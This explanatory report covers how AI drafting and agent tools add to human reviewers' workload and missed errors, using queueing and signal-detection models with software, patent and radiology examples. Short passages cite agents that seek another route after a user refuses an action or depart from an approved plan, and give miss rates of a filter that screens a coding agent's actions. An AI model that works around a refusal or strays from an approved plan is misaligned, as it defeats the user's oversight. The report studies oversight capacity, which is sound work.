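# AI tools that increase reviewers' workload and errors: how the hazard arises, is classified and is measured

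## Workload, review and hazard: the basic ideas

Many organisations let an AI system write, sort or recommend only if a person checks the output before anyone acts on it. A reviewer is any person who must check, approve or correct a system's output before or while it takes effect, such as an engineer who signs off a report, a doctor who confirms a suggested diagnosis or an operator who watches a control room. Some laws require a reviewer; Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on review capacity, points out that such rules presuppose that reviewers have the capacity to scrutinise what they approve. An AI tool can use up that capacity by giving the reviewer more to read, more alarms to dismiss or more prompts to approve, even when it works exactly as its makers intended.

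Suppose a consultancy's analysts write technical reports, and one of four senior specialists must approve each report before a client sees it. The analysts get an AI drafting tool, and within a few months they produce 40 drafts a week instead of 20. Each specialist now has ten drafts a week to read instead of five, in the same working hours. The specialists can work longer, let the queue grow, read faster, or sign some drafts without really reading them. Overtime and queues are easy to see, but hasty reading leaves almost no trace because the signature on the report looks the same as before.

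The case is invented, but practitioners describe something close to it. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, draw on an industry panel they held in New Zealand. They write that a person with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and that the expert who receives it then spends hours correcting it. They estimate that the writer used to do about 80 percent of the work and the reviewer 20 percent, and that these shares have now swapped. Reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes "let it go". These are impressions from a discussion, and no one measured how long the work took.

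*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. By April 2026, the company's engineers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, while the pool of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

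Yet the share of changes that engineers later had to undo did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such figures miss defects that nobody reverts. Humans therefore checked the changes less, but we can't tell from the data whether more errors got through. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in open-source AI research code, where changes with traces of AI authorship typically got human review less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses the tools than with how reviewers treat AI code.

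### What workload is

Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to the time and mental capacity available. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, surveyed the literature and found no universally accepted definition. Rey-Becerra, Tegtmeier and colleagues (2026), in *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*, report over 60 definitions in use. Most of them describe a task that makes demands and a person with limited resources to meet them. Longo and colleagues also note that many definitions treat workload as the portion of a person's capacity that a task takes up, which excludes tasks that demand more than the person has. This omission matters for review work, because a queue of drafts can easily require more hours than a reviewer has.

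Task volume is the number of items. The distinction is familiar in medicine, where *Developing an Integrated Evaluation Model for Physician Comprehensive Workload* separates objective workload, the quantity of tasks, from the mental workload of the doctor who performs them. A count of items can overstate or understate the work involved. Naito compares a patent application that has three claims and a ten-page specification with one that has fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references, yet each counts as one application. At the software company, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61 while the number of pull requests tripled, so a count of pull requests probably understates how much code the reviewers faced.

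Workload also varies with the person and the surroundings. Longo and colleagues use "complexity" for a property of the task and "difficulty" for what the person perceives, so the same draft can be more difficult for a new reviewer than for an experienced specialist. In their example, pupils in a noisy classroom are likely to have a higher workload than pupils doing the same exercise in a quiet one.

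Workload is only one cause of fatigue. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017), which lays down rules for air traffic services, defines fatigue as reduced mental or physical performance capability that results from sleep loss, long wakefulness, the phase of the body's daily rhythm, or workload. Too little work can also tire people, so reducing workload is not always safer. Rey-Becerra and colleagues interviewed six dispatchers at a German energy supplier, who described long, monotonous stretches in which their attention faded, though a network failure could happen at any moment. The dispatchers found the sudden change from calm to pressure especially exhausting.

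Stress is harder to define because the standards use the word differently. The European Commission uses it for what a person experiences when facing a possible source of pressure. That experience may be bad, neutral or even good, depending on how well the person thinks they can cope. The international ergonomics standard ISO 10075-1, as Rey-Becerra and colleagues explain, uses "mental stress" for the outside influences and "mental strain" for their immediate effect on the person. In the everyday sense, which is close to the Commission's, a person's stress may not match their workload. For example, a conscientious specialist may feel wretched about reviewing ten drafts a week, while a colleague who has given up reading the appendices feels fine. A survey that measured only stress would identify the specialist as the one in difficulty and miss the colleague, who is no longer reviewing the drafts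 in full.

### The reviewer's two errors

A reviewer can go wrong by letting a real error through (a miss) or by blocking or sending back a sound item (a false rejection). A reviewer could avoid every miss by rejecting everything, or every false rejection by approving everything, so neither the miss rate nor the false rejection rate means much without the other. A false rejection differs from a false alarm, which is a warning or flag, usually from the tool, where nothing is wrong.

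Suppose one draft in ten at the consultancy contains a serious error, and the specialists catch nine in ten of those. The proportion they catch is their catch rate. At 1,000 drafts a year there are 100 faulty ones, and 10 get through. Double the drafts and 20 get through, even if the specialists check as well as ever. If the extra load also pulls the catch rate down to eight in ten, the number is 40. Naito writes this in general form. With *V* outputs per period, a probability *p* that an output contains an error and a probability *d* that the reviewer detects it, the number of misses is

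*V* × *p* × (1 − *d*),

while the number of errors that the organisation gets to see is *V* × *p* × *d*. In the example the errors caught rise from 90 a year to 160 while the misses go from 10 to 40. A manager who counts only caught errors would conclude that review had never worked better.

False rejections are easier to notice, since whoever wrote the rejected item may complain. They can also happen in large numbers. According to Naito, the computer-science section of the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting review and position papers in 2025 unless they had already passed peer review, citing a surge of submissions that it attributed largely to AI-assisted writing. Some of the papers it now turns away are presumably good. Where a miss can kill someone, an institution may reasonably accept many false rejections to avoid it. This has limits, because a false rejection can also harm someone,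 as when a doctor wrongly dismisses a correct AI warning about a patient.

### Hazard, severity, likelihood and safety margin

A wet supermarket floor is a hazard even before anyone slips, because somebody could get hurt. *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001), a set of requirements for air traffic management (ATM) from EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation safety organisation, defines a hazard similarly, as "any condition, event, or circumstance which could induce an accident". The European Commission later replaced "an accident" with "a harmful effect" and kept the rest of the wording. Its version suits desk work better, since a flawed report rarely causes an accident.

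Severity is how bad the effect of a hazard would be, likelihood is how often to expect that effect, and risk combines the two. On the wet floor, a bruise is fairly likely and a broken hip much less so. A shop that merged these into one middling score would lose the information it needs to choose between a warning sign and a new drain.

Another reason to judge severity and likelihood separately is that they require different evidence. Safety assessors can often work out how bad an effect would be by reasoning through its consequences, but estimating likelihood requires counts, and a new system has none. When EUROCONTROL published its scheme, it could describe the effects in all five severity classes, but it had a tolerable probability only for the most severe, at 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour, and left the other four blank until enough data came in. Judging the two separately also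 guards against the common mistake of describing an event as mild because it seems improbable. Under the EUROCONTROL scheme, the worst credible effect determines the severity class, and the more severe the class, the rarer the hazard must be.

At the consultancy, the severity of a missed error depends on what the report is for. An error in a brochure embarrasses the firm, while an error in the load calculation for a footbridge could make it collapse with people on it. The specialists' workload changes how likely these outcomes are, but not how severe they are. In aviation, however, workload also counts towards severity. EUROCONTROL tells assessors to consider a hazard's effect on the workload of flight crews and controllers when they decide how severe it is, and aircraft certification likewise grades crew workload as an effect of its own.

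A safety margin is the distance between normal operation and harm, such as the gap a driver leaves to the car in front. EUROCONTROL defines a loss of safety margins as a situation in which an aircraft is too close to something else and the ability to recover is in jeopardy. Recovery depends on people, so it seems reasonable to count the spare capacity of operators and reviewers as part of the margin, although this goes further than EUROCONTROL's definition, which concerns aircraft and their distance from things. A specialist with a free hour each afternoon can use it to examine a draft that looks odd, but with ten drafts a week she may have no such hour. Margins can shrink for a long time before any harm occurs, just as a driver can tailgate for years without a collision.

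Engineers rarely rely on a single margin or check. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *ATO SMS Manual* (2026), which covers safety management for its air traffic services, describes layers of defence with gaps that open and close. An accident happens only when gaps in all the layers coincide. Some gaps are momentary oversights, which the manual classes as active failures. Others are latent conditions, which may lie dormant for long periods. A reviewer is one such layer. Under this scheme, missing an error is an active failure, while a standing shortage of review time looks much more like a latent condition because it exists before any faulty draft arrives.

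### Three situations that call for different remedies

**The tool fails** when, for example, the drafting service goes down or returns half a document. EUROCONTROL defines failure as the inability of a system element to perform its intended function, or to perform it correctly within specified limits. People tend to notice an outage, and the remedy is repair or a backup.

**The tool works, but its output is wrong.** For example, it produces a fluent paragraph that cites a study nobody wrote. Most people have this case in mind when they ask for a human check, but reviewers don't always catch the error. Naito cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted after peer review at two leading computer-science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. The boundary between this case and outright failure is blurry because it depends on what limits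 the maker specified. The obvious remedy is to make the tool more accurate.

**The tool works as designed and makes checking harder.** The drafts may be better than the ones the analysts used to write, but there are twice as many, they are longer, and they all read smoothly whether or not the analysis is sound. Better accuracy does not remove this load. Naito divides review into deciding what kind of statement something is (a fact, an inference, an opinion), judging it by the standard that fits, and acting on the judgment. A more accurate tool mainly reduces the judging, largely because reviewers who rarely find errors stop looking as hard. The argument is theoretical and Naito has not calibrated it, but it is plausible for any tool when a person is still responsible for its output.

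From here on, the main subject is tools that work as designed but still make checking harder. This problem overlaps with that of wrong output, since a reviewer short of time lets more wrong output through, but it is much easier to overlook. An investigator who looks for a fault in the drafting tool will not find one, and may then write "human error" and close the file. The FAA warns against stopping there, because a flaw in how the system and the person fit together often lies behind events that people attribute to human error. The manual lists workload among its examples. The European Commission similarly defines a functional system as a combination of procedures, human resources and equipment. By that definition the four specialists are part of the system, so the system can fail even when the drafting tool works perfectly.

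### Loss, cause or cost

Added review load can be treated as a loss of safety in itself, as a possible cause of one, or as only a staffing problem. Suppose a year has passed at the consultancy and no client has found a serious error. On the first view, the drafting tool still made the firm's reports less safe in the week the drafts doubled, because the specialists lost spare capacity that was part of the safety margin. On the second, anyone who objects to the tool must show that it leads to more misses, and the flat revert rate at the software company is relevant evidence. On the third, the burnout and high turnover that Tate and Yang report among expert reviewers are bad, but an employer could treat them as staffing matters. The FAA makes a similar distinction in its own assessments, which exclude budget and labour questions and include occupational health only where it could affect the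 safe provision of air traffic services.

The choice between these answers determines who has to prove what. If added load is itself a loss of safety, the consultancy should have assessed it before the analysts started using the tool. If it is a cause of lost safety, the firm needs a way to measure the errors reviewers miss, which nobody has noticed. If it is only extra work, the specialists can raise it with their manager.

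## How an AI tool adds to the reviewer's work

Three quantities determine how busy a reviewer is: how many items arrive, how long each takes to check, and how much working time there is. Together they give the reviewer's occupancy, the share of available working time that the tasks require:

occupancy = items per day × minutes per item ÷ minutes available per day

Suppose a reviewer has 400 minutes a day for checking and receives 40 items that take 8 minutes each. The work needs 320 minutes, so her occupancy is 80%. Then an AI tool doubles the items to 80 but makes them tidier, so each takes only 6 minutes. The work now needs 480 minutes, an occupancy of 120%. Each item is quicker to check, but she can't finish them all. If she divides her day equally, each item gets 5 minutes instead of the 6 it needs. If she spends the full 6 minutes on each, she checks 66 items, and the other 14 wait or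 go out unread.

Naito writes the same limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is again the number of outputs, *L* the time needed to review one at the required depth and *C* the reviewer time available. *L* depends on how thorough the review is meant to be, so an organisation that has never specified that depth can always claim that its reviewers have enough time.

### Why queues form before the day is full

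Items arrive at uneven intervals, and some take much longer than others. When three drafts arrive at once, two wait, and the reviewer can clear the backlog only with spare time. She has 80 spare minutes a day at 80% occupancy and 20 at 95%.

The simplest queueing model has one reviewer, items that arrive at random, and checking times that vary widely around their average. With occupancy *ρ* written as a fraction, the average wait before the reviewer starts on an item is

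*ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*) × average checking time.

For 8-minute items, the wait is 8 minutes at 50% occupancy, 32 at 80%, 72 at 90% and 152 at 95%. The wait keeps rising as occupancy approaches 100%, because the divisor approaches zero, and at 100% or above the queue grows without limit. The formula holds only if reviewers don't speed up as the queue grows. Real reviewers do speed up, so a short queue may only mean that they are checking less.

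Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that multiplies this wait by (1 + *c*²) ÷ 2, where *c* is the standard deviation of the time per item divided by its average. In the simple model, *c* is 1. If every item took the same time, *c* would be 0 and the wait would halve. AI can raise *c* when most drafts need only a quick look but a few contain errors that escape review, come back later and take hours to repair.

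Suppose a team handles 40 tasks a day by hand, at exactly 8 minutes each. The team is busy 80% of the time, and tasks wait 16 minutes on average. With AI drafts, each task takes 4 minutes to review, but one in twenty needs an extra hour of repair. The average time per task falls to 7 minutes and the team is busy only 70% of the time, but the average wait rises to about 37 minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo call this gap between faster tasks and slower workflow the "variance wedge". The gap can close when the team is near its limit. At 48 tasks a day, the manual team is busy 96% of the time and tasks wait 96 minutes on average, compared with about 83 minutes with AI.

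Waiting matters most when an AI system passes doubtful decisions to a person. *SARC* (2026), a proposed governance framework for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps), points out that the rule for when to ask a human also determines how fast requests enter the human's queue. A designer therefore can't choose that rule without considering the number of operators. If a payment can be reversed for only 30 minutes and the average request waits 32 minutes, the human check will often come too late, however careful the operator is.

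### More items, and longer ones

An AI tool increases the number of items to review when it makes them easy to produce and there is no limit on submissions. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints in which authors who adopted language models raised their output by 24% to 89%, depending on field and background. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked this surge to AI-assisted drafting, but a single month is weak evidence.

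Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, hiring enough people to double the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Not every AI tool increases the number of items to review. One that suggests diagnoses to a hospital's doctors doesn't create more patients, and Naito excludes such cases from his argument. The relevant design choice is open submission, with no cap or price on what people send for review.

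Items can also get longer. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request labelled as AI-authored changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others. The amount to review also depends on the kind of tool, according to *Human Oversight and Overload* (Gəruslu, 2026), a synthesis of eight mostly practitioner sources. Autocomplete offers a short suggestion that a programmer can quickly accept or discard, while a chat tool may return an entire set of tests. Engineers who asked for code to validate data got alternative implementations, optional settings and extra helper functions, and then had to work out which version fitted their system. A tool that gives one short answer by default would save them some of this work, as would a narrower request, such as one test for one function instead of "all the tests we need".

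The fluency of AI text also adds work. In a human draft, a clumsy passage may show where the writer was unsure, and an experienced reviewer can start there. Bartolucci and Vivo note that AI alters such signals of quality, including clarity of style. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took fluent prose or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A reviewer who doesn't make that assumption has to check the smooth passages as closely as the rough ones. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) also warns that even an experienced researcher can lose track of which statements came from evidence and which began as AI suggestions. If the tool doesn't record where each statement came from, the reviewer has to work it out.

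### False alarms

If 1% of 1,000 items are faulty, a tool that flags 90% of faulty items and 5% of sound ones will flag 9 of the 10 faulty items and about 50 of the 990 sound ones. Only about 15% of its flags are right, even though it flags few of the sound items, because there are 99 times as many sound items as faulty ones.

The proportion of faulty items (the base rate) therefore matters as much as the tool's accuracy. If 20% of the items were faulty, the same tool would raise 180 true flags and 40 false ones, so about 82% would be right. Both base rates are realistic, since *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives a range of 1% to 20% for abnormalities in chest radiographs. A developer who tests this tool on a sample that is half faulty will find about 95% of its flags correct, but a buyer whose items are rarely faulty may be surprised to find most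 of the flags wrong.

Flags add to the reviewer's work if she must still read the unflagged items. At 4 extra minutes each, the false flags then take about 200 minutes, half her working day. If she may skip the unflagged items, she reads about 59 items instead of 1,000 but misses one fault. An organisation that introduces flags as an additional safeguard usually requires her to read everything, perhaps without working out how much time the false flags add.

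Designers choose the threshold at which the tool raises a flag. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a filter that screens the actions of Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. The first stage, which Anthropic set to err towards blocking, wrongly blocked 8.5% of actions in ordinary traffic and missed 6.6% of a small set in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. Adding a second stage, which re-examined whatever the first had blocked, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In this product a blocked action normally goes back to the agent, which tries something else, so people see few of the false alarms. If a person had to clear them, 10,000 harmless actions would produce about 850 alarms with the first stage alone and 40 with both. Besides taking time to clear, frequent false alarms can also change how people respond to true ones.

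### Explanations

Many tools give reasons for their suggestions so that the reviewer can judge them, but reading the reasons takes time. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked online participants to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI suggestion and then decided again. The second decision took about 1.9 times as long when the tool highlighted relevant data as when it gave only a suggestion, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a written explanation. All three explanations showed the same type of information, so the format alone made a large difference.

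These were lay people who typically took a few seconds, so the ratios may not hold for a doctor or an engineer. Many also hardly read the explanations, spending less than five seconds on them in 45% of cases. But even a little extra time per item matters to a busy reviewer. In the first example, one extra minute per item raises occupancy from 80% to 90%, and the average wait rises from 32 minutes to 81 in the simple queueing model.

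*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that programmers' workload rose by about 9% when they used AI to help them understand code, whether the piece of code was small or large. Experienced programmers fared no better. The study found no sign that the AI's explanations saved time by replacing part of the reading. The programmers still had to understand the code, and they also had to manage the exchange with the AI and compare its account with their own. An explanation seems more likely to save time when it leads straight to something the reviewer can check, such as the page of a report that contains a disputed figure, but the study doesn't test that.

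### Repeated approval prompts

AI agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that developers using Claude Code face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day. Suppose a developer gets 200. At 5 seconds each, they take only about 17 minutes. If a proper check takes 2 minutes, they take 400 minutes, roughly a full working day. A company can easily plan for 17 minutes of review while its safety policy relies on proper checks.

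How much checking a prompt requires depends on what it displays. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so the user has to open it to know what she is approving. In 80, users had let the agent proceed without asking, some of them to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

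Designers can make an agent ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products in which the user approves a whole plan instead of each step, and others with an "always allow" option, which reduces the number of prompts but lets the agent do more unchecked. The most common prompt design, a raw command on a single line, gives the reviewer little information to judge by. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. People may well examine plans more carefully, but plans may also need changing more often, and Anthropic published the figures to promote an automatic replacement for the prompts. The agent may also depart from an approved plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do.

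Refusing an agent's request can create more work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make these decisions, notes that agents look for another route after a refusal. That is useful if the user objected to one particular file, but if she objected to the whole idea, she may have to refuse it again in another form.

### Interruptions

A prompt also takes time after the reviewer has answered it, because she has to find her place again. Anthropic acknowledges that prompts often arrive in the middle of a project. If our first reviewer is interrupted 20 times a day and needs 3 minutes to recover each time, she loses 60 of her 400 minutes. Her 40 items now fill 94% of the remaining 340 minutes, and in the simple model the average wait rises from 32 minutes to about 128, even though the number and difficulty of the items haven't changed.

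A tool interrupts reviewers when it sends them each question as soon as it arises. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all its changes together, which also makes it easier to see how they fit. This works for changes that someone can undo, but not for sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file, where a check afterwards is too late to prevent the harm. *Radiologist burnout* describes a comparable contrast between screening images, which radiologists read in efficient, uninterrupted batches, and urgent stroke and trauma examinations, which interrupt their other work.

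### When only the hard cases remain

Removing easy items should reduce a reviewer's total load. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* cites studies in which AI could identify up to half of screening mammograms and 40% of outpatient radiographs as almost certainly normal, with no need for a human to read them. If 20 of a reviewer's 40 items take 4 minutes each and the other 20 take 12, removing the easy ones reduces her occupancy (the share of her working time spent reviewing) from 80% to 60%.

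If the reviewer's employer still counts items and gives her 40 hard ones because 40 has always been a day's work, her occupancy is 120%. Even a correct occupancy calculation may overlook her need for recovery. ICMI, a trade source for call centres, warns that an occupancy that staff can sustain with varied calls becomes unsustainable when every call is difficult, because the easy calls gave them time to recover. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* raises a similar concern about fatigue among radiologists, and adds that regularly seeing normal images helps them stay confident about what normal looks like. It presents these as risks and does not measure them. It also suggests keeping some normal images in the list, which would give up some of the time saved.

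### Who saves the time and who spends it

At the consultancy from the previous section, suppose that before the AI tool an analyst spent 10 hours writing a draft and a specialist spent 2 hours checking it. With the tool, the analyst needs only 2 hours, but the specialist needs 3, because the draft is longer and the analyst knows less about its contents. If output doubles from 20 to 40 drafts a week, the hours change as follows.

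| | Before | With the AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' writing time | 200 hours | 80 hours |
| Specialists' review time | 40 hours | 120 hours |
| Total | 240 hours | 200 hours |

The firm gets twice as many reports from fewer total hours of work, but each of the four specialists now needs 30 hours a week for review instead of 10. The 120 hours that the analysts saved don't help the specialists unless analysts can take over some of the specialists' work. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore treat capacity in their model as the time of the scarce reviewing group, not the organisation's total hours. By their reckoning, AI relieves an overloaded group only if review and later repairs together take less of its time than the old way of working did.

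There is evidence of such a shift in open-source software. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu and Poonacha K., 2025) compared projects before and after GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, arrived. Output rose, mainly because less experienced contributors produced more. The core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. The extra reviewing seems too small to explain the whole drop, but code written after Copilot arrived also needed more rework, and that burden fell on the core developers too.

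Sometimes the same person produces and reviews the work. A software practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) reported working harder with AI, partly because being able to do more brought pressure to do more, and partly because being accountable meant reading the result "line by line". That person at least experiences both the work saved and the work added, and can decide to generate less.

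When the person who saves time with an AI tool isn't the person who reviews its output, the first has little reason to stop using it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute over what software teams should do about this. One side sees human review as the bottleneck that limits the gains from AI, and the company StrongDM has even instructed its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". The other side wants people to remain accountable at every step. A single company can at least weigh the time its writers save against the extra time its reviewers spend. A patent office can't do this for its applicants, who each save hours of drafting while its examiners have to find the hours to read the result.

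## How added workload leads to missed errors

The reviewer in the earlier queueing examples has 400 minutes a day and used to receive 40 items. Suppose that 5% of items are faulty and that she catches 90% of the faulty ones. She receives two faulty items a day and misses 0.2 on average, or one a week. If an AI tool doubles the volume to 80 items and her catch rate falls to 80%, she misses 0.8 a day, a fourfold rise like the one at the consultancy. The extra volume doubles the number of missed errors, and the lower catch rate doubles it again. How far the catch rate falls depends on how people work under load, which psychologists have studied mostly in cockpits and control rooms.

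More errors can also get out while her catch rate stays the same. If she gives each item the full 6 minutes it needs, she still catches 90% of the errors in what she reads. But she has no time for 14 of the 80 items, and if those go out unread, they contain 0.7 errors a day. Adding the errors she misses in the items she does read brings the total to about 1.0. In this example, she lets out more errors by reading carefully than by hurrying, unless the unread items are held until she can read them.

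### What a busy reviewer gives up

If she divides her day equally among the 80 items, each gets 5 minutes instead of 6. She has to leave something out, probably the slowest check, such as comparing a figure with its source. She may also rely more on shortcuts, such as approving a report because its author is usually careful or because it looks like one she approved yesterday. These shortcuts work most of the time, which makes them hard to give up, but they fail when a familiar-looking report contains an unusual error. Safety analysts sometimes model the effect of time pressure by multiplying a basic probability of error by a fixed factor.

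People under pressure also tend to concentrate on whatever seems most urgent and take in less of everything else. For example, in August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 flew into high ground while approaching Guam at night, killing 228 of the 254 people on board (FAA, *Boeing 747-300*). According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) conclusions reproduced in the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), the captain was preoccupied with the glideslope, a radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway, which was out of service that night. He didn't properly check his position and altitude against the chart, lost awareness of where the aircraft was, and descended too early. The NTSB cited his fatigue and poor training as contributing factors and did not blame an excess of tasks, so the crash illustrates narrowed attention but doesn't prove that workload caused it.

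The captain lost situation awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing and what comes next. A desk reviewer needs it too. A reviewer who remembers Monday's reports may notice on Thursday that three of them rely on the same outdated dataset. If she reads each report in a hurry, between interruptions, she may judge them separately and miss the connection.

Busy people also postpone or drop tasks that nobody is waiting for. The approach controller at Guam handed flight 801 to the airport tower and then stopped monitoring it, although he was still responsible for monitoring it. He later described his traffic as light to moderate, so even an ordinary workload can displace this kind of task. In review work, the equivalent might be checking that an author corrected last week's error. A reviewer can skip that check for months without any change in the number of items she approves.

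### Sensitivity and response criterion

A reviewer may miss an error because she can't tell that the item is faulty, or because she has doubts but approves it anyway. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates these two causes. It assumes that each item arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, and that faulty items arouse more on average, though some sound items seem more suspicious than some faulty ones.

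Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion is the degree of suspicion at which the reviewer rejects an item. If *H* is her catch rate and *F* is the proportion of sound items she wrongly rejects, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve (0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.64 for 5%). Suppose our reviewer used to reject 5% of sound items. Her *d*′ was then 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.93 before rounding. Her catch rate can fall to 80% through a loss of sensitivity or through a shift in her criterion.

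| | Before the tool | Lower sensitivity | Less willing to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per day | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| *d*′ | 2.93 | 2.49 | 2.93 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Sound items rejected | 5% | 5% | 1.9% |
| Misses per day | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| False rejections per day | 1.9 | 3.8 | 1.4 |

She misses the same number of errors in both cases, but her false rejections double when her sensitivity falls and decline when she becomes less willing to reject. A manager who hears fewer complaints from authors might conclude that review has improved, when the reviewer is only approving more items. A reviewer who can no longer tell good items from bad needs more time or better information, while one who approves items she doubts may need permission to send them back.

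Losing time lowers sensitivity because the reviewer gathers less evidence. In a simple version of the theory, each minute of reading adds an independent piece of evidence, and *d*′ grows with the square root of the time. If our reviewer has a *d*′ of 2.93 at 6 minutes per item and goes on rejecting 5% of sound items, she catches about 85% of errors at 5 minutes. If interruptions also take an hour of her day, she has 4¼ minutes per item and catches about 79%. Real reading is less regular, because some errors are obvious in the first minute and she can find others only by opening the source.

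The criterion depends on costs and on how common errors are. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, list these among the factors that determine where a person should set it. In the standard formula, a reviewer should reject an item when the evidence favours "faulty" over "sound" by a ratio greater than

(1 − *p*) ÷ *p* × cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of a miss,

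where *p* is the proportion of faulty items. At 5% faulty, the first part equals 19, so a reviewer who considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false rejection should reject whenever the evidence favours "faulty" at all. If a better tool cuts the proportion to 1%, the first part rises to 99, and she should require evidence about five times as strong. Workload can move the criterion in the same direction. Explaining a rejection usually takes longer than approving an item, so a false rejection costs her more when she is short of time.

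### False alarms from the tool

Many organisations try to protect a busy reviewer's sensitivity with a tool that warns her of likely errors. The tool also misses errors and raises false alarms, and researchers distinguish two ways people depend on it. Compliance is how they respond when the tool raises an alarm, and reliance is how they behave when it doesn't. One might expect false alarms to damage only compliance and misses to damage only reliance.

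Dixon and Wickens tested this with pilots who flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched four gauges with the help of an alarm. According to a summary by Dixon and colleagues, more misses by the alarm affected only reliance, while more false alarms seemed to affect both reliance and compliance, though the evidence for this was statistically weak. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley therefore ran a more sensitive experiment with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. The student had to report when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials.

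One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect alarms were therefore right in 60% of trials. The researchers told participants in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many misses |
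|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

The group with many false alarms did worse on both measures than the group with no alarm. It also did worse on the joystick task, even in trials where the alarm stayed silent, presumably because participants no longer trusted its silence and kept checking the gauge. The response criterion did not differ significantly between groups, but with about eight people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate shift.

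The lower sensitivity came mainly from reports of failures that had not occurred. Judging by how often participants agreed with the alarm, those who received many false alarms still caught about 93% of failures, compared with about 96% in the groups with the perfect alarm and the miss-prone one. But they reported a failure in about 30% of the trials without one, compared with 7% for the perfect alarm. The experiment is therefore good evidence that false alarms cause delay and false rejections, but much weaker evidence that they cause misses. In review work, the delay would take time away from other items and might lead to misses there, but the experiment did not test this because the students never faced a growing queue.

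Other research supports tolerating false alarms. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots watched for conflicts with other aircraft, using an alert that produced four false alarms for every miss. Both their accuracy and their performance on a simultaneous flying task improved. The right balance between false alarms and misses therefore depends on the task, and a designer who cuts false alarms without regard to the added misses may leave reviewers worse off.

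### When an aid is worse than none

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how reliable an aid must be before people do better with it than without it. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies, scored each by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance, and fitted a straight line relating the scores to reliability. The line crossed from harm to help at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. Reliability here means the proportion of all cases the aid gets right, including those where it correctly gives no alert.

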